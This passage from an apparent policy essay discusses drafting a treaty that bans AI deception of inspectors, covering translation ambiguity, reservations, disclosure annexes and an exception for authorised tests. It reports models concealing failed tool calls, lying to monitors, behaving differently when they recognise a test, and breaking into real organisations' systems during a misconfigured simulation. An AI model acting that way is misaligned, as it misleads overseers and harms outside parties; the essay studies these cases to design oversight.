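United Nations treaties are normally written in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Under article 33 of the Vienna Convention, each authenticated text has equal authority unless the treaty gives one of them priority. Readers must presume that a term means the same thing in every text. If the texts differ in meaning and the ordinary rules of interpretation cannot remove the difference, readers must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose.

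The International Court of Justice used that rule in the *LaGrand* case. In March 1999 it ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while the court heard the case. Arizona executed him the same day. Germany and the United States disagreed about whether such orders are binding. The English text of the court's Statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French text uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". In 2001 the court chose the binding meaning because an order that governments could ignore would defeat the purpose of the Statute.

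A ban on deception would leave more room for the English and French texts to differ. The English word "misleading" can describe an innocent mistake, while "deceptive" usually suggests intention. The French *trompeur* can mean either. A French developer could argue that *trompeur* in the statement clause requires an intention to deceive, while an English regulator could argue that "misleading" does not. The phrase "know is or might be false or misleading" reduces the problem by stating the mental element separately.

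Translation creates a further difficulty for countries whose languages are not official at the United Nations. The official German translation of article 49 is headed *Betrug*, the crime that requires financial loss. The translation has no authority in international law, but a German judge is likely to read it first. If the translators also used *Betrug* for the open clause, developers' lawyers could argue that none of the variants in the inspection example counts.

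Numbers avoid this problem because they mean the same in every language. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that prohibits AI systems above an initial threshold of 10²⁴ computing operations. That figure has aged quickly. It is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations in California's definition of a frontier model. Miotti expected the threshold to need revision and provided for a conference at least once a year.

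Drafters could get some of the same clarity from worked examples. An annex in each language could describe the four variants of the inspection example and state the required result for each. A judge unsure of a word's meaning could then check how it should apply in these examples. The Indian Contract Act has included such illustrations since 1872, among them the one about the unsound horse.

### Optional elements and reservations

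Some governments will sign only if they can keep part of their own definition of fraud. A treaty can allow this by making an element optional, as the cybercrime treaties do with dishonest intent in forgery. Otherwise a state can attach a reservation, a statement that it does not accept part of the treaty or accepts it with changes. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. The International Court of Justice developed the object-and-purpose test in 1951 for the Genocide Convention, but states often disagree about how to apply it.

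The results for the inspection example suggest which elements could be optional. A state that required an intention to influence the overseer would still cover variant A, where the developer wanted the approval. Requiring that someone be fooled would exclude variant C, and requiring financial loss would exclude all four variants. The treaty could therefore let states require intention for prison sentences but expressly forbid them to require financial loss. Without that express ban, other governments would have to argue that a reservation requiring loss defeats the treaty's purpose.

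When a state makes a reservation to a treaty, other states can normally rely on the same exception in their dealings with it. This is a useful deterrent in trade agreements but would not help much here, because a model that gets through a weak inspection in one country can be available everywhere within hours. Developers would also have a reason to seek approval first in the country with the narrowest rule, so states should be free to refuse to recognise approvals granted under a narrower definition than their own.

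States may also want stricter rules. Miotti's draft allows states to regulate AI on other criteria or below the treaty's thresholds. A similar provision in a ban on deception would leave France free to apply its broader rule on deliberate silence. The draft is less useful for resolving disagreements about interpretation. It requires states to consult and seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so two readings of the same clause could persist indefinitely.

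### Listing what developers must disclose

Silence is easiest to treat as deception where there is a specific duty to disclose, as in the EU's definition of fraud against its budget. The annex to the statement clause could require disclosure of the results of all tests for dangerous abilities, known cases of the model acting outside its instructions, any changes since the last inspection, and tests that the developer started but could not complete.

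The last item covers the behaviour described in the study of broken tools. If an agent cannot open a file and gives an answer anyway, the inspector gets a result that looks complete. Guo and colleagues also found that strict output formats made concealment considerably more common. A form that offers only "yes" and "no" could therefore produce some of the false answers the treaty is meant to prevent. Every question should include an option such as "could not test", with space for an explanation. Opus 5.5's reports of the faulty test in Vaid's study suggest that at least some models will disclose a problem even when cheating would be easier.

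Lists leave gaps that developers may find, and *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents themselves might also exploit loopholes in a treaty, with or without orders from a state. An annual review conference could add items to the annex. Until it does, the consent clause's rule on deliberate silence could cover new abilities. States that objected to such a broad duty could limit the consequence of a breach to withdrawal of the approval.

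It can also be difficult to show what a developer knew when it submitted its file. The Future Society reports a suggestion from the Athens Roundtable that developers make tamper-proof cryptographic commitments about their systems' abilities before deployment. A developer could seal its test results this way without publishing them. If a dispute arose, the developer would have to open the record, and nobody could quietly replace a bad result with a better one. The commitment would not reveal a test that the developer never recorded.

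### An exception for authorised tests

Researchers have good reasons to create deception. They ask models to lie to a monitor to test whether it detects the lie, and they plant false results to check whether inspectors are paying attention. Without an exception, the statement clause could prohibit both. Exempting everything that happens during a test would be much worse, since the exemption would cover all the episodes described above, including the fake identities.

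A narrower version could read: "The prohibition does not apply to false information that a responsible person authorised in writing before a test began, provided that it reaches only people and systems that are part of the test." This would protect a researcher who instructs a model to lie to a monitor. It would not excuse a model's unprompted denial, or an instruction to reach a goal "at all costs", because in neither case has anyone authorised a particular falsehood. Mythos 5's messages to the maintainer would meet neither condition, since nobody authorised them and the maintainer was not part of the test.

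The condition about who receives the information is necessary because people can be wrong about where a test ends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 records. It found the fourth only in August, while collecting records for an outside evaluator.

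Narrowing the exception could discourage developers from looking for unprompted lies in the laboratory. A treaty could therefore require them to report any they find and fix the problem before release. Like California's law, it could penalise only failures to report.

Good behaviour in a test may also be weak evidence, because the model may have recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's records, readings from inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic published little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly could not tell whether newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders less often because they were better aligned or because they were more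 likely to suspect a test. Inspectors should therefore be able to revise a pass under the effects clause once they can compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary use.

Finally, the exception should not depend on whether the model thought it was in a test. In 89% of runs in AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. This was correct, but Mythos 5 made similar claims about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a treaty accepted a model's belief that it was being tested as an excuse, developers could benefit from training models to doubt that anything they encounter is real.
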